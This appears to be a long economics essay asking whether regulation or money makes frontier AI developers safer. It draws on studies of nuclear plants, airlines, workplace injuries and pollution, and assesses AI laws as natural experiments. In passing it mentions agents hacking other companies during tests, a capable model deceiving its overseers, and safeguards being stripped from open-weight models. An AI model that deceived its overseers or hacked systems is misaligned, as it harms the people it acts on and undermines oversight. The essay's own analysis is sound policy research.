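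In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that after deregulation, U.S. nuclear plants had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Workers were also exposed to less radiation. The plants produced more electricity over the same period, which might have been expected to cause more incidents. The NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* reports that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency. But unsafe events are rare, and Hausman describes the safety estimates as noisy.

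The proposed explanation is that safety became more profitable. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so a plant selling power at market prices earned large operating profits, and its owner lost a lot of money each day of an unplanned shutdown. A utility with regulated prices had less to lose. In terms of the simple model, in which a developer weighs safety spending against its own losses, the sale increased what the owner would lose in an accident, so the owner took more care.

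The claim that the sales made reactors safer now looks doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems in the data and methods of earlier research on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and found that the sales had a much smaller and less significant effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was consistently insignificant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their points in the same journal. These data also give little support to the fear that profit-seeking owners would make reactors much more dangerous, although a small deterioration would be hard to detect.

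Even if the original result is right, it does not justify leaving AI developers to the market. Hausman stresses that the explanation depends on a strong safety regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without this threat, an owner could keep earning from a risky plant. Owners also have limited liability for a catastrophe, so, like Shavell's judgment-proof firms, they have a weak incentive to prevent one. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has no future profits to protect and may skip repairs. A failing AI start-up could be in a similar position.

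A shutdown also costs a rich company more than a poor one, unlike a fixed fine. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals roughly 16 minutes of its revenue. An order to take all its models off the market for one day would cost it about 90 times as much in lost sales. The EU's AI fines are a partial exception because they can rise with a company's turnover.

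No American regulator has standing power to shut down unsafe AI models the way the nuclear regulator can shut down unsafe plants. The Commerce Department's order to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the government can take a model off the market. But a single order differs from a permanent regime in which developers know what would trigger a shutdown and can avoid it. Amodei's proposal for an agency that could block dangerous models would come much closer to such a regime. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let inside would also come closer, though they can't order either company to stop.

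The effect of standing oversight also depends on how experienced the inspectors are. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, studied inspectors at American nuclear plants. The regulator tends to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raises the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. This is a small effect on a measure of practice, but Amore and colleagues calculate that it corresponds to about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry. A new AI regulator would have no inspectors with long experience of frontier developers unless it hired them from those developers.

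### Why the results may not carry over to AI

The effect of inspections is easier to measure in workplaces than at frontier AI developers, because workplace injuries are common and inspectors visit many similar sites. Johnson's data covered roughly 150,000 inspections. The federal lottery included more than 13,000 workplaces, and its main result still missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suppose a frontier developer has ten serious incidents a year and an inspection prevents 9% of them. That is a difference of about one incident, which is too small to distinguish from chance with only nine developers to study.

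Even the nuclear study has no direct measure of catastrophic risk. Hausman had to assume that fires and malfunctions become more frequent when the risk of disaster rises. This is plausible for a reactor, where engineers understand how a small fault can grow into a large one, but less certain for AI. A developer could stop its agents from hacking other companies during tests and still be no closer to preventing a more capable model from deceiving its overseers.

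The largest difference is that workplace inspectors usually know what a safe workplace looks like. OSHA's press release about a poultry plant in Georgia, which Johnson's working paper describes, listed missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. An employer who reads this knows what to fix. Some AI precautions are similarly clear, such as running the tests a developer has promised in its framework or appointing an executive in charge of risk, and inspection could plausibly get more developers to take them. Inspection would do much less for alignment, which Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, thinks is held back by a lack of knowledge.

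## Evidence from other industries on money

A company's finances can change while its safety rules stay the same, for example when a tax cut brings it a windfall or a loan falls due at a bad time. Economists have used such changes to study whether money itself makes companies safer. Their best evidence comes from airlines, ordinary workplaces and factories that release toxic chemicals.

### Airline profits and accidents

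*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profits in the previous year. Rose counted any event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Such events are hard for an airline to hide. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs.

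An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with an average safety record in the 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95% interval runs from about 14% fewer accidents to 1% more, so this estimate could be due to chance.

Profit and safety may also share a cause. Competent managers may be good at both making money and maintaining aircraft, in which case a poorly managed airline would have low profits and many accidents even if neither caused the other. Rose therefore compared each airline with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in competence. The link between profit and safety should have weakened if competence explained it, but the estimated link became stronger and more precise.

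This check can't rule out changes in management as the cause, since a careless new chief executive could lose money one year and cause accidents the next. Rose had no outside event that made some airlines richer but not others, so her study is weaker evidence of causation than the later ones.

The link also depended on airline size. In the version that compares each airline with itself, a margin 7.6 points higher went with 19% fewer accidents at small airlines, 13% fewer at medium ones and 5% fewer at the six largest. The estimate for the largest is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to outside funding, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have watched them more closely. The first explanation concerns resources and the second concerns regulation, and her data can't be used to distinguish between them.

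Rose also studied less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, but at the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. She warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. The same may be true of careful AI developers.

### Injuries after a tax holiday

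Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at about 25,000 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. Their first analysis was an ordinary regression, in which a rise in a company's debt of 22% of its assets, a typical difference between companies, was followed by 5.6% more injuries at its workplaces the next year. Debt in later years didn't predict current injuries, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt. But they don't treat this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, and cash reserves had no link to injuries once they compared each workplace with itself over time.

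They then looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. One was a 2004 tax holiday, when the American government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies brought home $312 billion. Only companies with profits abroad could benefit, so the holiday divided companies into two groups.

Cohn and Wardlaw found 949 workplaces whose parent company had made a profit abroad from 2001 to 2003. The other workplaces differed in several ways, including that buildings and equipment made up 39% of their parents' assets, compared with 32% for the 949. To make the comparison fairer, Cohn and Wardlaw used each parent's debt, cash, size and other characteristics to estimate the probability that it had foreign profits. They then paired each of the 949 workplaces with the one from the other group whose parent had the closest probability.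 After matching, buildings and equipment made up 32% of parents' assets in both groups.

A difference-in-differences regression then compared the two groups' changes in injury rates from 2002–03 to 2005–06, controlling for changes that affected a whole industry or state in the same year. Injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically before 2004, which supports the assumption that they would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

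Injuries at the workplaces of companies with foreign profits fell by 0.6 per million hours worked relative to the others, or 2.4% of the average rate of 24.7. This result just missed significance at the 5% level. A second version of the analysis, which models the number of injuries at each workplace directly, gives a fall of 7%, with an interval from 1% to 13%. When Cohn and Wardlaw paired workplaces only within the same industry, the first result became clearly insignificant while the second barely changed, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

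Debt made a large difference. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates imply that the tax holiday changed injuries per million hours by

0.6 − 6.3 × (debt ÷ assets)

This is a fall of 1.9, or about 8%, for a company with debt worth 40% of its assets, and a rise of 0.6 for a company without debt. The effect is zero when debt is about 10% of assets. These figures are rough, but they are what we would expect if extra money helps companies that were short of it and does little for the rest.

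Multinationals might instead have used the money to move dangerous work abroad, which would also lower injuries at home. Cohn and Wardlaw found no sign that these companies shifted jobs towards safer industries, though they couldn't see what happened inside each workplace.

The researchers also used two other shocks. Companies with a lot of debt to repay when credit became scarce in 2007–08 had more injuries afterwards. This comparison is less convincing, because injury trends at these companies already differed from those at other companies before the crisis. The other shock was a rise in oil prices, which gave oil companies more cash to share among their businesses. Injuries then fell at their workplaces that produced no oil, but the sample contained only 150 of these workplaces, from 19 companies.

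The three shocks hit different companies, so no single flaw easily explains all three results. If we scale each shock to the same size, an increase in annual cash flow worth about 15% of a company's assets reduces injuries by 8–12%. The scaling relies on guesses about how much cash each shock brought in or took away.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), a working paper, supports the same conclusion. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more influence over how it operates. The paper finds that their pressure to cut costs makes work less safe for ordinary employees.

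An older study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw criticise its small sample and add that a company can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule. For example, it could shorten workers' training. Similarly, an AI developer that ran short of money could have fewer people checking its test results and still publish a complete safety framework.

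### Toxic releases where enforcement is weak

Research on factory pollution tests more directly whether the effect of money depends on regulation. Treating or recycling toxic by-products costs more than releasing them, and American plants release about 65% of theirs untreated. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) measured how listed American companies' toxic releases changed after three events that gave them easier access to money.

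The first event was the same tax holiday that Cohn and Wardlaw used, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The second was a rise in the value of companies' land and buildings, which let them borrow more. The third was a flow of money into mutual funds, which temporarily raised some companies' share prices and made it cheaper for them to issue new shares. Xu and Kim report in a summary for PRI, a UN-backed investor network, that the three events reduced toxic releases by 8–18%.

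Financial constraints had a larger effect where enforcement and outside monitoring were weaker. Small polluters, which the Environmental Protection Agency watches less closely, responded much more to a shortage of money than large ones did. Companies that were short of money also shifted pollution-control spending from areas with looser rules to areas with poor air quality, where penalties are heavy.

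An invented example shows what this means for the two explanations of AI safety. The figures are scores for safety practice.

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of money | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Enough money | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Effect of money | +0.5 | +0.2 | |

Money matters less under strong enforcement, because companies keep taking precautions even when cash is short. The same four numbers also imply that enforcement has the most effect on companies that are short of money. The simple budget model predicts the opposite, because in that model a law has no effect on a developer too poor to comply. But Xu and Kim studied listed companies, which can usually find the money for a precaution if the penalty for skipping it is high enough. Their result isn't evidence about start-ups that can't.

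The evidence on how money and enforcement interact is also weaker than the evidence on money alone. The three events changed companies' finances more or less by accident, but regulators choose where to be strict. Areas with dirty air may contain different kinds of industrial plants, which may respond differently to money for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

The working paper *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility* finds that toxic emissions fell at companies that could borrow more easily after a change in American monetary policy, which again suggests that money helps. But the new investment in pollution control went mainly to plants at greater risk of extra regulatory costs. Money therefore seemed to matter more where the regulatory threat was greater, while Xu and Kim found that it mattered more where enforcement was weaker.

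Both can be true if companies first cut precautions whose absence no regulator will notice, and first spend new money on problems that will soon bring a penalty. An AI law that covers some dangers well could draw a developer's limited safety staff away from the others.

*Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) studies laws in several American states that made it easier for companies to borrow. Companies that gained access to debt reduced their toxic emissions, and those that had found it hardest to borrow reduced them more.

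### Spending on responsibility in good times

Workplace safety and pollution control can save a company money later by preventing lost working days or fines. Managers may also spend on good causes simply because they can afford to. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) studied this using ratings of companies' social responsibility. During the internet bubble of the late 1990s, companies that had been short of money could suddenly raise it easily, and their ratings temporarily rose relative to those of companies that had always had enough.

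This result is a reason to be cautious about the common claim that being responsible raises a company's earnings. If money makes companies responsible, richer companies will tend to be more responsible even when responsibility earns them nothing. Analysts may make the same mistake about AI developers if they see that Anthropic is both careful and rich and conclude that being careful is profitable.

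Responsibility ratings may rise during a boom because managers have useful projects waiting for funds, or because they enjoy spending other people's money on causes they like. In *Do Managers Do Good With Other People's Money?*, Cheng, Hong and Shue tested the second explanation with a regression discontinuity, comparing companies where a shareholder proposal to tighten control over managers narrowly passed with companies where it narrowly failed. Ratings then grew more slowly where the proposal had passed, which suggests that some of the spending depended on managers' freedom from such control.

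Neither study measures safety directly. A rating that rewards charitable giving could rise in a boom while precautions stay the same. But safety research that won't improve a product for years is exposed to the same pressure, and an AI developer that goes public takes on investors who may question that research.

Money may also matter less for spending whose only purpose is safety. De Haas, Martin and colleagues, in *Managerial and Financial Barriers to the Green Transition*, studied 10,769 companies in 22 emerging markets. A shortage of credit held back investment in new machinery and vehicles that happened to be cleaner. But investment meant to cut pollution depended mainly on how well a company managed environmental matters, and less on credit. By analogy, a grant might help a small AI developer buy more secure servers, but it would do less to create a safety team at a company whose leaders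 don't want one.

### What a rich developer in a race would do

Money can therefore affect safety in at least three ways: it can relieve a budget limit, give a company more to lose, or allow discretionary spending in good times. These mechanisms lead to different predictions about a developer that has plenty of capital but loses money every year and is racing its competitors.

| Mechanism | Effect of more money on this developer's safety |
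|---|---|
| Relief from a budget limit | About zero, since it can already pay for the precautions it wants |
| More value to lose | Positive if an accident threatens its value more than falling behind does, otherwise zero or negative |
| Discretionary spending | Small during the race, because managers have an urgent use for spare cash |

If budgets limit safety, then safety should depend on a company's access to capital, not its profit. A company can lose billions a year and still pay for every test it wants if investors keep funding it. The tax-holiday study supports this reading, because the benefit appeared at companies with substantial debt but not at those with little.

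The second mechanism is harder to isolate. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical increase in a company's injury rate went with a 6% fall in its market value the following year. Companies may well lose money through poor safety, though bad management could cause both the injuries and the fall in value. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite research on airlines by Dionne and colleagues, which found that debt affected accidents only at companies that owed more than they owned. This finding fits both mechanisms, because the owners of such a company have little left to lose, as in the judgment-proof model, and the company may also be unable to borrow for maintenance.

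An unprofitable developer can still have a lot to lose, because its value lies in the profits investors expect later. A catastrophe could destroy those profits, but so could a competitor that gets ahead. If managers think the competitor is the greater danger, a higher valuation could make them hurry.

The closest evidence on hurrying comes from mines. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how safety in American metal mines changed with world metal prices. Higher prices made the mines richer, yet injuries and safety violations increased substantially. When a mine received more cash without a change in the value of its output, injuries fell.

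High prices gave mines more cash for precautions (the income effect), but also made it more expensive to stop a machine for repairs (the substitution effect). The substitution effect was generally stronger. Both effects also apply to Anthropic's safety compute.

An AI boom is more like a rise in metal prices than a tax refund, because developers receive more money just as demand makes delays costlier. A regression of safety on revenue would combine the two effects, and could show no effect even if both were large, because they could cancel out. The comparison with mining has limits, since miners are in physical danger and a mine can't take the whole market by getting ahead of its competitors.

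### Why more money may stop helping

These studies give good evidence that a shortage of money can make companies less safe. The result holds for several kinds of shock and for both injuries and pollution. None of the studies found that companies with ample money keep getting safer as they get richer, and several found signs that they don't. The largest airlines showed no clear link between profit and accidents, and companies with little debt showed no detectable benefit from the tax holiday.

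BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Peter Madsen's research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. The riskiest airlines were close to their goal, where a small saving on maintenance could determine whether they met it. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to hit a target.

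This pattern conflicts with Rose's simple finding that higher profits go with fewer accidents. It may not be causal, since the evidence for it doesn't come from an outside shock. But it resembles the race model, in which developers cut corners when they are close enough to a competitor for doing so to affect who wins. In that case, a developer just behind the leader could be less careful than a poorer one with no chance of winning.

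The estimates also describe only modest financial changes. The tax holiday was worth about 4% of the average affected company's assets, so its effect is not a safe guide to what would happen at a developer whose revenue grows more than tenfold in a year. Workplaces and factories could also buy known precautions, such as better hoisting cables or waste-treatment equipment, whereas much of alignment is still unsolved.

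The evidence is more informative about a developer whose funding suddenly stops. A loss-making company would then reach a real budget limit, its owners would have less to lose, and its managers would have no spare cash, so all three mechanisms should reduce safety. Its existing models could still do as much harm as before, with fewer people to watch them.

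## Instruments and cutoffs that could test AI developers

Economists could separate the effects of money and rules in those industries because a lottery or a tax holiday changed one of them for many companies at once. AI developers have also faced sudden changes in rules and money, and more are coming. None of the seven changes in this table is a good instrument yet, although a few could become useful with a better comparison group.

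| Event | Date | Companies it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | Developers of the largest models offered in California |
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | January 2025 | Developers in the US training models with more than 10^26 operations |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | 2026 | Companies that make or use AI for purposes such as hiring |
| Illinois audits | From January 2028 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
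| US chip export controls | From October 2022 | Chinese developers |
| Funding shocks | Various | Developers that depend on the investor or market in trouble |
| Revenue surprises | Mostly 2025–26 | Developers whose products sold better than planned |

### Vetoes, repeals and delays

The veto of SB 1047 looks like a natural experiment because it stopped a strict bill that needed only a signature to become law. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists requirements that were in the bill but are not in SB 53, including safety procedures before training starts, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. If regulation makes developers careful, they should have stopped preparing for these requirements after the veto.

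But the bill's duties had not taken effect, so the veto changed only what companies expected. If they had thought the bill had a 50% chance of becoming law, the veto reduced expected regulation by half a unit. With β at 0.2, practice would fall by 0.1 points, which is hard to detect. Companies also had reason to expect another law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Governor Newsom convened a working group after the veto, and SB 53 was written to carry out its recommendations. The veto also followed objections from the tech industry, so it wasn't independent of the companies. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks came about four months after the veto, and a rush to meet it could have hidden any decline.

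President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The timing followed from an election, so developers' safety practices didn't cause it. However, the revocation is a very weak instrument, because the order had bound hardly anyone. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that threshold in the group's data. The order may still have affected a few companies, because developers also had to report models they were still training. The revocation also fails the exclusion restriction, because the same election changed federal policy on chips, energy and military contracts.

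Unlike most of the other candidates, the revocation has a good baseline. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden White House at the end of 2024, a few weeks before the revocation, and someone could apply the same 30 indicators again. A fall in the scores would suggest that pressure from Washington had mattered, although it couldn't separate the effect of the order from that of the voluntary promises, whose sponsor left office the same day. We would learn less if the scores stayed the same, because a company that has hired testers won't necessarily dismiss them when a rule lapses. Repealing a rule may therefore have a smaller effect than adopting it did.

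The EU's delay is a poor test of frontier developers because it mainly affects other companies. The postponed duties were due in August 2026 and now start in December 2027 at the earliest. They cover AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, while the duties for general-purpose models began as planned. A frontier developer may sell to a bank that faces the postponed duties, but that link is indirect. The delay could support a decent study of companies that make hiring software, if researchers could find out which had started to prepare and then stopped.

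*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large developer's annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, so start dates will differ between developers. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audits would start around 1 April. Researchers could compare its safety practices before and after that date with those of developers already under audit.

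A developer's revenue determines when its audits must start, so the requirement begins just as the developer becomes richer, which makes the effects of audits and resources hard to separate. Levi and colleagues also suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. If many do, a baseline from late 2027 will already include part of the audits' effect. The audits may not last, since the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. If a court or Congress ended the requirement after a year or two, researchers could study another repeal, this time of a duty that companies had actually carried out.

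### Chips, investors and sales

Since October 2022, American export controls have limited the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. The controls are attractive as an instrument for resources because the US government did not base them on how well these developers tested their models.

Export controls may have reduced resources by less than it seems. For some time, Nvidia could sell a modified chip called the H800 to China. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, the unrestricted version, but worse memory and slower connections between chips. A developer with plenty of H800s lost some efficiency but could still train large models.

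The exclusion restriction is a bigger problem, because the controls also changed politics. They gave the Chinese government a reason to want its own developers to succeed, and foreign customers a reason to worry about relying on them. Developers can respond by releasing open-weight models, which customers can run themselves. Open release makes safeguards easier to remove, so safety can suffer even if the developer has enough chips. If the controls reduce resources by 0.4 units and the true γ is 0.5, practice should fall by 0.2. If the change in release strategy lowers it by another 0.1, the estimate becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, which overstates the effect of resources by 50%.

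A developer short of chips may also have weaker models, with less hacking or bioweapon ability to test for. It would then do less safety work because its models required less.

Comparing Chinese developers with each other would remove some of these problems. Those that held many advanced chips in October 2022 faced the same politics as those that held few, but a milder shortage. However, there are only a handful of Chinese developers, and the ones with many chips were probably the biggest technology companies, which differ from start-ups in many other ways.

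A funding shock is most useful when it starts outside AI. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's models. But Anthropic already had the money, so its budget changed little. FTX's founder was also a major donor to AI safety research, so the collapse hurt outside researchers whose work developers use. The shock could therefore affect developers' safety practices through that research as well as through their budgets.

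Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Researchers could therefore repeat the part of Xu and Kim's study that used mutual fund flows. Cheaper capital would change little at Anthropic, which already had plenty of cash. It might matter at MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu.

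California could create a cleaner test of whether resources make developers safer. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. If the state let small developers apply and had more applicants than it could serve, it could choose by lottery. The winners would then gain computing power for reasons unrelated to their safety. The result would apply only to small developers, but they are the ones for which a lack of money could plausibly explain weak safety practices.

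Revenue surprises are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A researcher could measure the surprise as the gap between forecast and actual revenue. But if Claude sold better than expected because it had become more capable, it also needed more safety work. Growth also made delays more expensive, as high metal prices did for mines.

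A better instrument for a developer's revenue would be changes in its customers' budgets. Suppose one developer sells mostly to banks and another mostly to software companies. If banks generally raise their technology budgets, the first developer gains revenue without having changed its models. Researchers would need each developer's sales by industry from before the budgets changed.

### The $500 million cutoff

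The revenue cutoff in SB 53 is appealing because developers just above and just below it have similar resources but different duties. However, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), frontier developers on both sides of the cutoff must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Those above it must also publish a framework and comply with it, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A jump in safety at the cutoff would measure the effect of these extra duties, not of the whole law.

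It would also mix the effects of several laws. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, as Mondaq explains. In March 2026 the state switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois uses it too. Once all three laws are fully in force, a jump at $500 million in revenue will show their combined effect.

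#### How many developers are near it?

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A useful comparison therefore needs developers that exceed the compute threshold and have revenue near $500 million, say between $250 million and $1 billion.

Public figures don't show any developer with revenue below $1 billion that has used enough computing to fall under the law. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five had revenue above $1 billion in 2025, counting their parent companies' revenue. (Brookings also claims that no current model exceeds 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 times that.) Mistral and Z.ai had revenue below $1 billion, but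 Epoch estimates that by mid-2025 their largest models had used only about a fifth and a third of the required computing, respectively. Either company may have trained a larger model since then, so the count could now be one or two.

Few companies just below the revenue cutoff are likely to reach the compute threshold. Denain and Wu estimate that a run of 10^26 operations on H800 chips costs between about $120 million and $560 million, assuming that developers rent chips for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and get 15–35% of their peak speed. Final training runs were only 10–23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies they studied. Even with the lowest run cost and the highest share, a developer would spend more than $500 million on R&D compute. A company just below the revenue cutoff could spend that much only with investors' money.

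As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross the compute threshold. Epoch's 2025 report projected around 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. But California may change its thresholds before then. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 2027, whether to update the law's definitions so as to keep the fullest duties on "well-resourced" developers. If the legislature raised the revenue cutoff to $1 billion, the change would be a better natural experiment than the original cutoff, because developers between the old cutoff and the new one would lose duties without becoming poorer.

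#### Bunching, affiliates and early compliance

*More on SB 53*, in the newsletter *Out of Control*, which is critical of the bill, warns that such cutoffs distort companies' growth, citing France's fifty-employee threshold. But holding back sales to stay under $500 million would probably cost a fast-growing AI start-up more than writing a framework. Rapid growth also leaves few developers near the cutoff, so the McCrary test for bunching would have almost no companies to count there. A company whose revenue triples every year has about an 18% chance of ever reporting annual revenue within 10% of $500 million.

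Developers can also avoid the duties by keeping their computing below 10^26 operations. The law counts computing for the original training run and later fine-tuning, but apparently not for separate experiments to decide how to train the model. A developer could therefore shift computing from the final run to experiments. *Out of Control* describes another strategy, which is to license someone else's model and customise it. A study that looked for bunching only in revenue would miss both strategies.

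Whether SB 53's fullest duties apply depends on a developer's revenue combined with that of its affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer or is under common control with it. The law probably covers xAI, for example, because of SpaceX's revenue. The law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors. Two developers with equal group revenue can have very different AI budgets.

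Early compliance would make the estimated effect too small. A developer's revenue in one calendar year determines its duties in the next, so a developer that has earned $300 million by June can anticipate those duties and start work on a framework. An analyst who then compares that developer with one just above the cutoff may find no difference.

An earlier version of the bill might have had a similar effect. Before it passed, legislators raised the cutoff from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. Some developers between the two cutoffs may have prepared for duties they never faced. Nothing in the final law changes at $100 million, so the old cutoff is still useful as a placebo. If safety practice jumps there as well, something other than SB 53 is probably responsible.

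### Europe's threshold counts models

The EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, applies to individual models, so there are more units to compare. Epoch's list from mid-2025 has 33 models at or above the threshold. Epoch believes another 22 are below it but can't rule out that they reach it.

All 33 predate the Act's duties for such models, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The list indicates how many models a study might include, but it can't yet be used to measure the Act's effect. The leading developers' flagship models have since gone well past 10^25, so the models near the threshold will increasingly come from smaller developers or be the leaders' cheaper products.

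Outsiders also can't always tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch sometimes infers it from a model's test scores. These estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates of no more than 2.2 times the threshold, though some of those estimates rest on firmer information than test scores. Putting models on the wrong side shrinks the measured jump. The errors would also hide any bunching of models just below 10^25.

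The European Commission is better placed to run the comparison, because developers must notify it when a model crosses the threshold. It could use its own figures and publish only the result. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, so the Commission would need to record which models it exempted from the duties for that reason.

Even with perfect data, the effects of the duties would spread to models below the threshold. A developer with even one model above 10^25 must have adequate security and a process for reporting incidents, and it would probably use the same security team for its smaller models. If the law improved safety equally above and below the threshold, there would be no jump to measure.

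### How large an effect could anyone detect?

Suppose a law binds five of ten developers and an analyst compares the changes in their safety scores. The usual target is an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. The smallest effect that meets it is

multiplier × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and the standard deviation measures how much the scores vary when the law has no effect. The multiplier is about 3.2 for ten units and 2.85 for sixty. With five developers in each group, the answer is 3.2 × √0.4, or about 2.0 standard deviations.

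Seven companies appear in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, and the changes in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 points. The law would have to raise scores by roughly 0.6 points, nearly the difference between a C and a B−, for a study to detect its effect. Excluding xAI, whose score collapsed, would reduce the standard deviation to 0.10 and the detectable effect to 0.2 points, but a researcher can't drop a company just because its score moved a lot.

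The result is even less encouraging for harm. If the standard deviation in serious incidents among similar developers were half the average, an effect of 2.0 standard deviations would mean preventing every incident. Federal workplace inspections had a far smaller effect.

Sixty models give an analyst less statistical power than sixty independent observations would, because the same people train a developer's models, test them and decide when to release them. If one model has poor safeguards, the developer's other models probably do as well. If all sixty were independent and half were above a threshold, an analyst could detect an effect of 0.74 standard deviations.

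Suppose each of the ten developers has six models, and half of the variation in scores comes from differences between developers. Scores for models from the same developer then have a correlation of 0.5, and the sixty models provide about as much information as 60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5), or 17, independent ones. If the law applies to whole developers, there are still only ten units to assign to the two groups, so the multiplier stays at 3.2.

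| Data | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 developers, one score each | 2.0 |
| 60 models, wrongly treated as independent | 0.74 |
| 60 models from 10 developers, correlation 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 models from 10 developers, correlation 0.8 | 1.8 |

The real distribution is less even than this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, and nine other developers made the remaining 14. Counting every new version of a model separately would make the sample look larger without adding much information.

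A threshold like the EU's helps because it can divide one developer's models. If each developer had three models above 10^25 FLOP and three below, an analyst could compare models from the same developer and detect an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. But safety practices spread most easily between such models, so this comparison is the most likely to miss a real effect, even though it is the most precise.

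All these figures are optimistic for a regression discontinuity, because models far from the cutoff contribute little to the estimate. Even a simple randomised comparison would need about 350 independent developers to detect a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

### A study protocol

Researchers can't get a large sample of frontier developers, but they can measure the existing ones better and more often. A study of the Illinois audits would be a good start, because researchers can still collect a baseline before the audits begin.

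The researchers should publish their plan before 2028, including the outcomes, the developers, the dates and the statistical test. Comparisons using the same index led to opposite conclusions about the new laws depending on which edition was the baseline, so a researcher who could make such choices after seeing the data could reach almost any conclusion. One main outcome is enough. If they tested twenty and there was no real effect, we would expect one to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

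The main outcome measured should be developers' conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to information such as compute allocation and governance records, and letting them interview staff. Auditors with this access could fill in most of the following table.

| Outcome | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of promised tests completed before release | Conduct | Auditors |
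| Safety's share of R&D compute | Conduct | Auditors |
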